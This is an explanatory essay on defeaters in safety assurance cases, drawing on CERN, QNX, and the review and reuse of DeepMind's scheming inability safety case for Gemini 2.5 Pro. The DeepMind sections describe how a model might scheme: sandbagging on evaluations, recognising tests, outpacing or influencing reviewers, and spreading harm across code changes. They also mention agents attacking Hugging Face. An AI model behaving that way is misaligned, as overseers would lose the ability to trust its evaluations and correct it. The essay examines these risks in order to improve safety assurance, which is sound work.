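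Both figures are easy to overrate. A doubt counts as relevant even if CERN's documents had already answered it completely, as they had for most of the 102. The recall figure leaves out any doubt that neither group thought of. CERN's engineers also commented on a finished argument, which may have drawn their attention to what was already there. If they had first written their own list of doubts, the overlap between the two lists would have given a better idea of how many were missing.

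The people involved were not independent either. Critical Systems Labs built the case with its own software, Socrates, and the three CERN engineers who reviewed it are co-authors of the study. They were the obvious reviewers because they knew the collider, but an outside specialist might have been less willing to accept every doubt as relevant. The team has published the full case, so anyone can check it.

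Writing the case took 91.9 working days, including the time spent learning about the system. Viger and colleagues call this negligible beside ten years of development and $200 million, but almost any review would look small by that comparison. They did not compare the method with other uses of the same time, such as a conventional assurance case or another hazard analysis, which would be more useful. The total also appears to leave out the time of the five internal reviewers and the CERN engineers. Even without that time, the work took about nine days for each of the ten doubts that the public documents did not explain.

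The case may also be valuable because it records why CERN's engineers trust the system, which will matter when they retire or change jobs. Viger and colleagues point out that teams normally write a case while still designing a system, when a good doubt can change the design. They expect precision and recall to be lower for less mature systems, whose documentation may be incomplete. But these systems probably also have more undiscovered flaws, so the method could find more flaws even if more of its doubts were false alarms.

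### Experience elsewhere in industry

Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of Critical Systems Labs had already described their experience with seven other systems in *Eliminative Argumentation for Arguing System Safety* (2020), which Viger and colleagues summarise. Four of the systems were automotive, two were for railways and one was an industrial controller, and the cases ranged from 14 to 513 boxes. Diemert and Joyce reported that the method increased confidence in the cases and helped with independent safety assessment. Their experience also suggested that engineers found the method easy to learn, and that a list of residual doubts helped explain risks to managers, regulators and customers.

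This experience is broader than that of QNX or CERN, but it is harder to check because the complete cases are not public and the lessons are practitioners' informal observations. Greater confidence is also an ambiguous benefit, since the Nimrod safety case gave people confidence that was misplaced.

In interviews that Diemert and colleagues published in 2024, all 19 practitioners said they relied on reviews by colleagues or outsiders to gain confidence in an assurance case. Twelve used defeaters and nine used checklists. They generally preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about calculating confidence as a number.

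Twelve out of 19 does not mean that most safety engineers use eliminative argumentation, because Diemert and colleagues use "defeater" for any explicit doubt or counter-claim in an argument, in any notation. They also interviewed people who were easy for them to reach. Diemert works for Critical Systems Labs, which specialises in assurance cases and has used eliminative argumentation for several of them, so his contacts may well know more about defeaters than most engineers.

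One practitioner said that defeaters had revealed about 25 problems. It would be unwise to count this as separate support for the QNX result, because the account resembles Hobbs's so closely that it may describe the same project.

The practitioners named several obstacles to assessing confidence:

- the extra work it takes;
- a lack of guidance on how to do it;
- results that depend on who makes the judgement and how others interpret them;
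- doubts about whether the methods can be trusted.

These complaints are about confidence methods in general, but all of them can be made about defeaters. The most obvious is extra work, because each new doubt needs an answer and the practitioners had no agreed rule for when to stop. Subjectivity makes this worse. A busy team without guidance could also write the weak, "confidence-inflating" defeaters that *Defeater Cards* warns about.

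Writers on the CERN team used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same thing, and reviewers could not tell whether the words had different meanings. Such confusion could easily lead reviewers to raise false doubts or miss real ones. The team agreed on a set of terms and rewrote the case to use them.

### The missing experiments

None of this evidence compares engineers who used defeaters with similar engineers who did not. There seems to be no published experiment that makes this comparison and counts the real flaws each group finds. *Safety Cases*, a research review, notes that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits of safety cases in general.

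The closest thing to such an experiment is in Hobbs (2015). *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* tested whether the notation used to write a safety argument influences its structure. Hobbs cites this work in his later paper on QNX as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. A less one-sided argument may be more likely to expose a dangerous flaw, but the experiment examined only the structure of arguments and did not test this.

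An experiment could also show what made the difference at QNX. Some teams would review a product in the usual way, others would do the same but ask staff for exceptions, and others would use full eliminative argumentation. All the teams would need equal time and a product with flaws that the experimenters knew about but the teams did not. If the first group found far fewer flaws than the other two, and those two did equally well, companies could get most of the benefit by asking staff for exceptions.

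In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin disputed that confirmation bias is the problem. Ladkin, a system safety specialist who has taught logic for decades, had not seen the bias systematically affect how his students judged arguments once they had learned the subject, and he greatly respected the safety assessors he worked with. His experience mostly concerns people judging arguments, whereas Haddon-Cave's complaint was about people writing them and choosing what to include. Whoever is right, the safety engineers at QNX didn't know about the static-analysis problem because they had never asked a question that invited the programmers to tell them. The programmers had judged the situation correctly and were already worried about it.

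## Defeaters in safety cases for frontier AI

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its most capable AI models at the time. The case concerned scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that even if the model had such aims, it lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm. The safety case also listed reasons this argument might be wrong.

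Six outside reviewers examined the case using Assurance 2.0 and published their findings in April 2026. In August, two of the reviewers and four new colleagues described an attempt to reuse the case at a fictional robotics company. DeepMind had meant the case to apply for about four months, and only to the models it tested and their immediate successors, so the case is no guide to today's models. But the later work shows what can happen to a developer's defeaters when other people work with them.

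### DeepMind's argument and its own defeaters

DeepMind made what AI researchers call an inability argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* contrasts this with a control argument, in which the developer accepts that a system could do harm and relies on safeguards to prevent it.

The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
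2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is knowledge of what the model is, where it is running and who is watching, together with the ability to use that knowledge. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported them like this:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | Employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and AI systems will have oversight at least as strong |
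| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Expert consensus |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Five tests that compare it with people |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness | Eleven tests, on which it did poorly |

DeepMind then listed its own defeaters. Five of them question the comparison with employees:

- a model might have an ability beyond human understanding, for example in programming, and do harm without anyone noticing;
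- it might act too quickly for its overseers;
- it might have more opportunities than a person, and so need less stealth;
- people might check its work less carefully than a colleague's, especially if it writes a lot of code;
- commercial pressure might lead the developer to weaken oversight.

The other defeaters concern the tests. Both sets of tests might be too hard or too specific to predict behaviour in real use, and the human results were few and noisy. The model might also do better with improved tools, or it might have deliberately done badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

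Most of these are undercutting defeaters. Even if employees are harmless under ordinary oversight and the test scores are correct, neither fact would establish what an AI system can do.

DeepMind called the defeaters important but said that the safety case would hold for the near future. It did not estimate the risks they posed or explain why those risks were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, each defeater therefore still prevents the top claim from being accepted.

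### The external review

The six reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which Barrett also edited, had recommended challengers from outside the developer because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

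The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then checked its structure, modelled the system, worked out how it could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, questioned every element, and then criticised each other's work. Their final list has 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already noted.

They had little contact with DeepMind. One of its researchers, Mary Phuong, clarified the intended top claim before the project began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review contains no reply. The reviewers name METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, from October 2025 and March 2026, as the closest earlier work, and say that their own differed in having only limited engagement with the developer. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.)

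#### An unclear top claim

The top claim in DeepMind's safety case was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind did not define severe harm. It described the setting as "internal deployment" without explaining whether this meant only DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with tools, memory and access to other systems.

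The reviewers had to supply their own definition of severe harm: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The missing definition mattered because a different threshold could have changed which incidents counted as counterexamples.

The top claim does not mention scheming either, although the argument and evidence are about scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately made the claim broad because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments about other ways the model could cause harm.

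#### Counterexamples to the first premise

DeepMind labelled its support for the claim about employees "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph stating that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. They looked for counterexamples and proposed two.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Both incidents required access to an important system and a failure of controls, but not exceptional stealth.

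The CrowdStrike outage is a good rebutting defeater for the claim, as DeepMind worded it, that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The Knight Capital loss was not severe by the reviewers' definition, because it was less than half of their $1 billion threshold and involved no deaths.

Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's paragraph was about sabotage. An accident makes it more plausible that a saboteur would get past the same controls, but does not prove it. The reviewers briefly mention a third example that fits better. In 2008, a trader at the French bank Société Générale deliberately made unauthorised bets that cost several billion euros, well above the threshold. But he also spent months hiding them, so his case suggests that less than top human-level stealth may be enough, not that stealth is unnecessary.

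How much these examples matter depends on how DeepMind words its top claim. If it keeps the broad wording, an AI system that causes a CrowdStrike-style outage by mistake would refute the claim. If it limits the claim to scheming, accidents would no longer count directly against it. Scheming is covert by definition, so the dispute would then be about how much stealth it requires.

Another of the reviewers' defeaters would still apply after this change. They argue that a model's surroundings can make up for some of the abilities it lacks. Its instructions might contain information that it would otherwise have to work out, and a series of actions that each look harmless might together do damage. A model could then need less ability than DeepMind assumed, even for scheming.

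The reviewers also argue that a model with only stealth or only situational awareness might still cause severe harm. They recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, rather than at least one. This would still not address harm that requires neither ability. In one of their scenarios, an AI coding agent changes some settings, a colleague approves the changes without seeing the danger, and customers lose an important service.

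DeepMind's evidence about situational awareness was also weaker than the label "expert consensus" suggests. It cited two sources to show that severe harm requires this ability. One describes how an AI system could deceive its developers by reasoning about its situation, but does not say how much awareness that would take. The other also discusses deception, but it describes failures that require no situational awareness as well, and DeepMind did not mention those failures. The reviewers concluded that the sources show situational awareness matters and comes in degrees, but do not support treating "basic" situational awareness as the danger threshold.

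#### What the tests could support

The reviewers used Bloomfield and Rushby's method to weigh the test results, but with categories such as "moderate" and "weak" instead of numbers, because the probabilities it requires would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
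| The model lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| The model does not reliably show the aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate |
| The model lacks the situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a setting. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model might fail all nine similar tests for one reason, such as poor skill with tools.

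Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support. Two others seemed to depend more on persuasion, speed or weak oversight than on stealth. The tests also examined the model mostly on its own, in single sessions. A company would more likely use it with tools and with memory that lasts across sessions.

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the results were "not directly useful". They recommend the exercise only if there is time. This is a modest endorsement of a step that Bloomfield and Rushby consider important, especially as Bloomfield was on the team.

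#### Open defeaters and a changing system

The reviewers assumed that DeepMind had accepted its own defeaters as residual risks, but they could not assess this decision because DeepMind gave no estimate or reasons. They also declined to assess overall confidence while the defeaters were unresolved.

They were also concerned about how long the case would last. Situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth, such as planning, make an AI system more useful. DeepMind was therefore working to give later models the abilities that the argument required them to lack. The four-month limit partly addressed this concern, but DeepMind did not specify any measurable change that would end the case sooner.

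The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a decision to deploy an AI system, but DeepMind may not have used it to make one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the case was a research exercise, omissions such as the lack of a list of hazards are less serious. The unsupported premise about employees would be a weakness either way.

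### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are separate structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. They did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

The first counter-case contains six arguments about the tests. One is that DeepMind did nothing to rule out sandbagging. The reviewers consider the reasoning circular, because a model with some strategic awareness might deliberately fail the tests, and DeepMind could dismiss this possibility only by assuming that the model lacked the awareness being tested for. Another argument is that tests of outward behaviour cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but does not act on it.

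The second challenges the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind never said who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could shut the model down. Reviewers get tired, come to trust a system that usually performs well, and may have too much output to read. If AI systems also help write the software that monitors them, the oversight is no longer independent.

The third argument is that testing a product is never enough. Before relying on DeepMind's results, a decision-maker would also need assurance that the company controls changes to the model, protects its testing tools from interference, has people with the authority to stop a release, and maintains a good safety culture.

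In the first counter-case, the reviewers connect the six arguments with "or", so one strong argument is enough. But they also say that the main problem is a combination of weaknesses, which "or" does not express, because six moderately worrying arguments joined this way are no stronger than the strongest one.

Some of the objections would also apply to almost any safety case of this kind. The reviewers point out that safety-critical industries typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion when failure could cause severe harm, and that no known method can show this by testing a system from the outside. Under that standard, DeepMind's argument would have failed even with better tests. This is a reason to avoid relying on tests alone, but it is much less useful to DeepMind than the complaint about nine similar tests, which it could answer by writing different ones.

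### What the structured review added

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues revisited their first impressions at the end of the project and found that many of the later criticisms had been obvious from the start, at least when they combined everyone's notes. Everyone could also see that the safety case was incomplete. With closer contact, they write, they might have rejected it early and asked DeepMind for the missing information.

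They list four significant concerns from the first reading that the structured review had not developed. Comparing these with the list of 20 defeaters and the work published in August gives mixed results.

| Concern at first reading | What became of it |
|---|---|
| The argument covers whether the model can scheme, not whether it is inclined to | Missing from the defeater list, but a similar point about motive came up in August |
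| It treats ability as all or nothing | Missing from the defeater list, though the check of DeepMind's sources found that awareness comes in degrees |
| A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively | Partly covered by defeaters about weak oversight and by the second counter-case |
| It is called an inability argument but seems to depend on control | Missing from the defeater list, but a main finding in August |

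The last of the four concerns may be the most important. Reviewers can easily miss it when they check an argument piece by piece, because each piece can look reasonable while the whole is mislabeled.

The structured work found problems that a quick reading probably would have missed. Somebody had to check the cited sources to find that they did not support a threshold, and sort the eleven tests to find that they amounted to about three. DeepMind can also see from the list which part of the argument each doubt concerns, and often how it might be repaired. But checking sources and looking for counterexamples are ordinary parts of a careful review, with or without Assurance 2.0.

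The reviewers published only the four early concerns that they had not pursued, so it is impossible to count how many of the defeaters were new. The method also influenced the first reading, because the team had studied Assurance 2.0 and its notation the week before. The reviewers found that people with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance spotted more concerns at first, so structure may help newcomers most.

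The team concluded that its work showed the value of such reviews. However, one member had invented the method, and the team did not compare its results with those of experts who spent four person-months on the case using another method. Anyone can test the specific findings by checking whether the sources support the claims, but the conclusion about the method needs more independent evidence.

### Objections from safety engineers

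In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York make a broader criticism of safety cases for frontier AI. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the name and some of the notation but left out much of the engineering.

Their main objection is that developers usually write the safety case after building the system. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during testing. They think a safety case for an AI system should cover the choice of training data and methods, the safeguards at release, and what the developer does until it retires the system.

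They also want hazard analysis to come first. Engineers would identify the events that could cause harm, reduce the likelihood or severity of each, and have a named person or body accept the remaining risk. DeepMind instead started from two abilities and argued that severe harm required both. The external reviewers found that DeepMind had described three kinds of sabotage as threats, but had not recorded their causes and severity or argued that the list was complete. A proper hazard analysis might have revealed harms that require neither ability before DeepMind settled on its first premise.

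Feakins and colleagues also criticise the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. They found the same gap in DeepMind's case. Without that argument, a reader has no stated reasoning to challenge with an undercutting defeater.

Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Haddon-Cave had suggested replacing safety cases with risk cases, and according to the York researchers, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

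As an alternative, they sketch a safety case with two hazardous events, a model helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and a model only pretending to share its developers' aims. Under each event, they place the controls used during development, at release and afterwards, which would make gaps easier to see. But a real case would contain many more hazards, and they acknowledge that nobody has established which ones belong in it. The sideclaim that the list is complete would be as hard to support as DeepMind's first premise.

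### The case rebuilt for a robotics company

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to use DeepMind's safety case as a component of another safety case. They invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants programmers to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. Over 12 weeks, team members played the experts who write the safety case and the managers who rely on it.

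The inherited argument did not transfer well. RobotCorp's limit for harm was any death, more than one injury or a loss of $10 million, far below the $1 billion that the external reviewers had assumed for DeepMind. DeepMind's argument also depended on oversight inside Google, which a customer does not get with the model. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's inability case was arguably a control case, as the reviewers had suspected on first reading.

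They add that even a genuine inability argument will probably stop working for the most capable systems. To show how far stealth and situational awareness had advanced, they cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

#### Replacing the claim about oversight

The team kept DeepMind's inability argument as one of three lines of defence but expected to remove it later. The second line is the robots' physical limits, which faulty code cannot override. The third is a new system for checking code before it enters the company's products.

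DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well for AI systems as for people was too vague to test, so Barrett and colleagues withdrew it. They propose instead to plant harmful changes in the code and measure whether the checks catch a target proportion of them without too many false alarms. The new claim is an improvement because a test could prove it wrong, though they have not set the target or collected any results.

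Ten defeaters concerned the oversight argument. The team recorded what it did with each one:

| Decision | Number | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 4 | The agent may program better than its reviewers, write more than they can read, spread harm over several changes, or influence them with its own descriptions |
| Moved to separate claims | 3 | Detection may come too late, the agent may improve during the approval period, or harmful code may already be in products |
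| Left to the inability argument | 1 | The model may have done badly on its tests deliberately |
| Partly cancelled | 1 | The checks compare code with approved requirements, which may themselves be wrong |
| Covered by the physical limits | 1 | A missed error in the code may lead to an injury |

The team cancelled the first four because the new case no longer assumes that a human reviewer can outsmart the agent. Cancelling a defeater is legitimate when the team has withdrawn the claim it attacked. But at least two of the four worries return elsewhere in the new case, so a reader who saw only the word "cancelled" would wrongly think they had gone away. RobotCorp now relies on a tool to find harm spread over several changes, and Barrett and colleagues admit that there is no established precedent for such a tool. They also plan to hide the agent's explanations from reviewers at first, but record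 a new defeater that the agent's description of a change could still direct reviewers' attention.

#### What stayed open

A separate table lists 18 defeaters for the whole case. The team addressed one by replacing the claim it attacked, and the other 17 remain unresolved.

| Subject | Defeaters | Unresolved | Unresolved and rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inability argument | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Oversight and controls | 4 | 3 | 2 |
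| The top claim and the scope of the case | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The three serious doubts about the inability argument came up in the external review. The model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, both halves of the evidence rely on the same method, and tools or memory may add abilities that the tested model lacked. Dropping the inability argument would remove these doubts from the case but leave RobotCorp dependent on its controls.

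The two serious doubts about oversight are that the agent may act faster than people can respond and that the parts of the code-checking system may all fail for the same reason.

The last serious doubt is that employees may change how they work in unpredictable ways after using the agent for a while. Barrett and colleagues say that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve this doubt. If "high" means what Bloomfield and Rushby call a significant risk, RobotCorp can't accept this doubt as residual either. The company would have to limit the consequences or not use the agent.

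With 17 defeaters still open, the team changed the manager's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls and evidence. This was a sensible response, and more useful than a confidence score would have been. But RobotCorp had no real deadline or competitors, and no executive had already promised the product to customers. Such pressures could make it harder for a company to postpone deployment.

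The team also found gaps by comparing its case with official British guidance on employees who misuse their access. The team had not considered that the agent might influence staff or help an outsider get into the company's systems. It had also said little about motive, which the guidance treats as necessary for harmful behaviour, along with capability and opportunity. An earlier brainstorming session for defeaters and a review of the argument had not revealed these gaps, which suggests that guidance from another field can be a useful source of doubts.

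The 18 defeaters also omit an inconsistency in the draft's risk limits. The team limited the total probability of unacceptable harm to 1 in 10,000 over three months. It assigned half of this to human malice, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to scheming, and left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases that it did not write. The share for scheming, 1 in 40,000, has to cover harm through both the robots' code and the company's other systems. Yet the draft allows that entire share for the robots' code alone, which leaves nothing for the other systems. Barrett and colleagues do note that they have not yet divided the share.

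## Defeaters written into the case or a separate devil's advocate

DeepMind listed defeaters for its own safety case, and outside reviewers then found ten more. A developer could go further and appoint a devil's advocate, who has to argue against the safety case whatever they believe. This can be a team that writes a counter-case or one colleague who objects in meetings. The choice affects who thinks of the objections and whether anyone has to answer them.

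### Four ways to organise the objections

| Arrangement | Who raises the doubt | Must anyone answer it? | What record stays | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors write defeaters | The engineers who write the case | Yes in Assurance 2.0, where an open defeater blocks the top claim; eliminative argumentation lets them leave it open | The doubt, the answer and the step they concern, all in the case | The authors' time for every doubt they list |
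| Outside reviewers add defeaters | People who had no part in writing the case | Only if the developer enters the doubt in its case | The same, or a separate list if the reviewers publish on their own | Learning the system, and access to confidential documents |
| A separate team writes a counter-case | A team with the job of arguing against the case | Only if the decision-maker asks for an answer | A second complete argument | Writing that argument, and judging between the two |
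| A devil's advocate objects in meetings | One colleague | Only if the chair insists | The minutes, if someone takes them | A few hours for each meeting |

Suppose only nurses took part in the keypad trial, although patients will also use the device. If the case's authors think of this doubt, they add it to the case, where it blocks the claim about markings until they deal with it. A separate reviewer who has watched patients struggle with similar devices is perhaps more likely to think of it, but the doubt blocks the claim only if the manufacturer adds it to the case. DeepMind's reviewers published their defeaters separately, so DeepMind was not obliged to respond.

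A counter-case team could argue at length that patients will misread the keys, and the manufacturer's safety board would then have two documents to weigh. A devil's advocate in a meeting might raise the same point, be told that nurses are "typical enough", and have no way to keep the question open.

Outside review also creates work for the developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends giving reviewers a statement of the decision the case supports, models of the system and its surroundings, the hazard analysis, and a justification for how long the case stays valid. DeepMind's reviewers worked without most of these. A company without these documents would have to write them first, although it arguably needs them anyway.

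In their manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby expect a different team writing a counter-case to come up with defeaters that the case's authors would not. But if the team works in complete independence, its argument may have a different structure from the original, and some of its objections may be irrelevant. They suggest starting with a mirror image of the original case. Each defeater that the authors have dealt with becomes a claim for the counter-case team to prove, and each of the authors' claims becomes a possible objection to the counter-case. For the keypad, the team would try to show that "the experts reviewed an old design", a doubt the authors had dismissed.

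Mirroring the original case keeps the two arguments comparable, but it also limits the counter-case team to the topics the original covers. A team that only reverses the keypad case would examine double presses, markings and key bounce, and might never consider anything else.

A counter-case can be much shorter than the case it attacks, because one strong defeater is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to computer security, where an attacker needs only one of the weaknesses a defender has to protect against. They also suggest that arguing for several related top claims may be more useful than arguing for the opposite of one. A keypad team could argue separately that the risk of a wrong dose is low, that the software has no critical defects, and that the device would still be safe in a patient's home. They left both ideas for later evaluation. DeepMind's reviewers have since written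 three counter-cases, but didn't compare this with other ways of spending the same time.

### Reasons to put the doubts in the case

A defeater in the diagram is attached to a particular part of the argument, so the engineer responsible for that part knows what to repair. An objection in a meeting or a separate report may be just as precise, but nothing in the format requires it. For example, one DeepMind counter-case includes the objection that testing a product is never enough, which no single change would answer.

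The rule that an open defeater blocks the top claim matters even more. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* lists flawed communication and reporting systems among its safety problems, because in a surprisingly large number of accidents someone had detected the unsafe conditions beforehand. When people already know about a danger, as they did with the Nimrod, another objector adds little unless someone with authority has to respond.

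Authors can also raise a doubt earlier than outside reviewers, who mostly see a case when it is nearly finished. If an author notices in the second week that two key symbols look similar, only a drawing has to change. By the time a reviewer notices, the manufacturer may have ordered the moulds for the keys and would have to throw them away.

Writing defeaters into the case may also have a social advantage. Bloomfield and colleagues want teams to see a defeater as a contribution to the case rather than a criticism of it. An evaluator might add one just to get a clearer explanation. A junior engineer may find it easier to add a defeater to a diagram than to contradict a manager in front of colleagues, although a manager who resents spoken objections may also resent written ones.

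The manifesto also suggests that software could lower the confidence in a claim that nobody has challenged, as well as in a claim with an open defeater. A team that wanted a high confidence figure would then have a reason to invite criticism, whereas the SEI's count gives it a reason to stop looking for defeaters. But a single weak challenge would remove the penalty, so somebody would still have to judge whether the challenge was serious.

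Finally, the record helps people who join later. Meeting minutes are a poor substitute because they are chronological, and few people would read several years of them to find out whether anyone had asked about patients in the trial.

### Reasons to distrust doubts the authors chose

The people who write an assurance case decide which doubts to list, and they have the strongest reasons to believe in the system. Hobbs wrote in 2015 that researchers had shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, consider this one credible. If confirmation bias affects the claims and evidence, it probably affects the defeaters too, because the same people write them with the same understanding of the system.

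Sham defeaters are one result, but a more common problem is probably that honest authors all divide up the subject in the same way. The keypad team divided entry errors into three kinds. If a patient presses the right keys but enters the dose in milligrams when the device expects micrograms, the three claims are still true, and only the sideclaim that the list is complete is false.

Outside reviewers can have the same problem, because those who begin by reading the case learn its categories too. *Lessons from External Review* therefore recommends that reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, then compare the result with the developer's analysis. The DeepMind reviewers used this approach to look for routes to severe harm that needed neither of the abilities in DeepMind's argument. The paper also recommends comparing the reviewers' and developer's judgements of how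 critical the system is, because that determines how much evidence to demand.

A long list of refuted doubts can also reassure a reader more than it should. Every case finished under Assurance 2.0 has no open defeaters, even if the system has a flaw that nobody noticed. A reader who knows that the team has finished would therefore expect to see no open defeaters whether or not the system is safe, so the likelihood ratio in Good's measure is 1 and the list has no weight as evidence.

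The list can still inform a reader if a defeater led to a redesign, or if a refutation relies on a test that the system could easily have failed. QNX's search was convincing because it exposed more than twenty real problems. A list of a hundred doubts that changed nothing would have been much less convincing.

### "A brief, not a debate"

Engineers can agree that a team should argue about its case while writing it, yet disagree about what the evaluator should see. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar as saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". On this view, the evaluator should judge the finished argument on its merits, without a transcript of how the team arrived at it.

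This is reasonable because old objections make a long document longer, and some concern a design that no longer exists. They can also draw the evaluator's attention to questions the team has already answered.

Bloomfield and colleagues reply that evaluators may want to know that the developers considered contrary points of view, and to see whether they dealt with doubts the evaluators themselves have. Evaluators aren't supposed to repeat the developers' work, so a record of earlier doubts could save them time. The two positions are close, since Bloomfield and colleagues also think that a refuted exploratory defeater plays no part in the finished argument. Their software can hide or reveal the defeaters, partly to suit people who think evaluators should review the argument independently of its developers.

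Since defeaters can be hidden, an evaluator could sensibly read the finished argument without them, write down any doubts, and then reveal the team's list. This keeps the list from limiting the evaluator's ideas, and the overlap between the doubts and the list gives a rough measure of how thoroughly the team searched. If the evaluator writes down 12 doubts and the team had already dealt with 10, the search was probably thorough. If the team had dealt with only two, the evaluator should be suspicious even if every defeater on the list has an answer.

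Shankar's comparison of a safety case to a legal brief also implies that somebody else needs to write the opposing brief. In court, a brief can be one-sided because the other side files its own and a judge reads both.

### Evaluators who try to show that the system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, wants the evaluator to act more like an opponent. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) restricts the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. The safety engineer Andrew Rae summarised her objection in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. According to Rae, she suggested that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of taking an adversarial role. A regulator in that role would try to show that the system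 is unsafe.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) connects her criticisms with Haddon-Cave's and accepts that a good safety case must also examine why a system may be unsafe. That search for dangers would take place inside the case, under its authors' control, while an adversarial evaluator would also search outside it. For the keypad, the evaluator could give the device to tired patients in a dim room and watch for a dangerous entry, regardless of the case's claims about markings. This trial doesn't depend on the authors' three kinds of error, so it could reveal the confusion between milligrams and micrograms.

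The burden of proof differs between trying to show that a system is unsafe and trying to show that its safety case is inadequate. Bloomfield and colleagues note in a footnote that if the top claim is "the system is safe" and the case leaves it unsupported, the team needs to do more work. If the top claim is instead "the argument establishes that the system is safe", then "unsupported" means the same as "false" in practice. A reviewer can therefore defeat the argument with one serious doubt that nobody can answer, while an evaluator trying to show that the system is unsafe has to find an actual danger.

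If a regulator approved every system that its evaluators failed to prove unsafe, the adversarial role would make approval easier, because a short or badly funded search would find nothing. The evaluators' attempt should therefore be an additional test, and the developer should still have to justify the claim of safety. A failed attempt is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found a danger if one existed. In *Safety Cases*, another mailing-list discussion, Rae suggests asking which tests would reveal the problems if the system lacked the properties it needs.

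Some regulators already work in roughly this way. In the same discussion, Peter Bishop of Adelard says that the UK's nuclear regulators require "independent confidence building measures", carried out by people separate from the supplier, that could in principle disprove the claim that the system is acceptable.

The offshore oil industry has a similar practice, according to *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Peter Wilkinson worked on the British offshore safety case regime after the Piper Alpha disaster and was the principal architect of Australia's offshore safety regulator. He agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias and says it is why Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He thinks her paper pays too little attention to this, and adds that regulators in both countries seem to have had higher status and salaries than their American counterparts,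 at least in the past.

Wilkinson was defending systems he had helped to build, but his point about status matters for any devil's advocate. An evaluator who is less experienced than the authors, or who hopes to work for them, may not press objections hard. A colleague who objects in meetings also needs a chair who will listen, while a regulator can withhold approval, which has much the same effect as an open defeater in Assurance 2.0.

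Accident records don't show whether regulators who challenge harder prevent more accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support this. But he agreed that there are few rigorous studies, because major accidents are rare and it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from other influences on safety. He also quoted a 2003 literature review by Vectra Group, which reported that some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically before doing the assessment for their safety case. Companies might lose this benefit if an outside opponent did all the searching for dangers.

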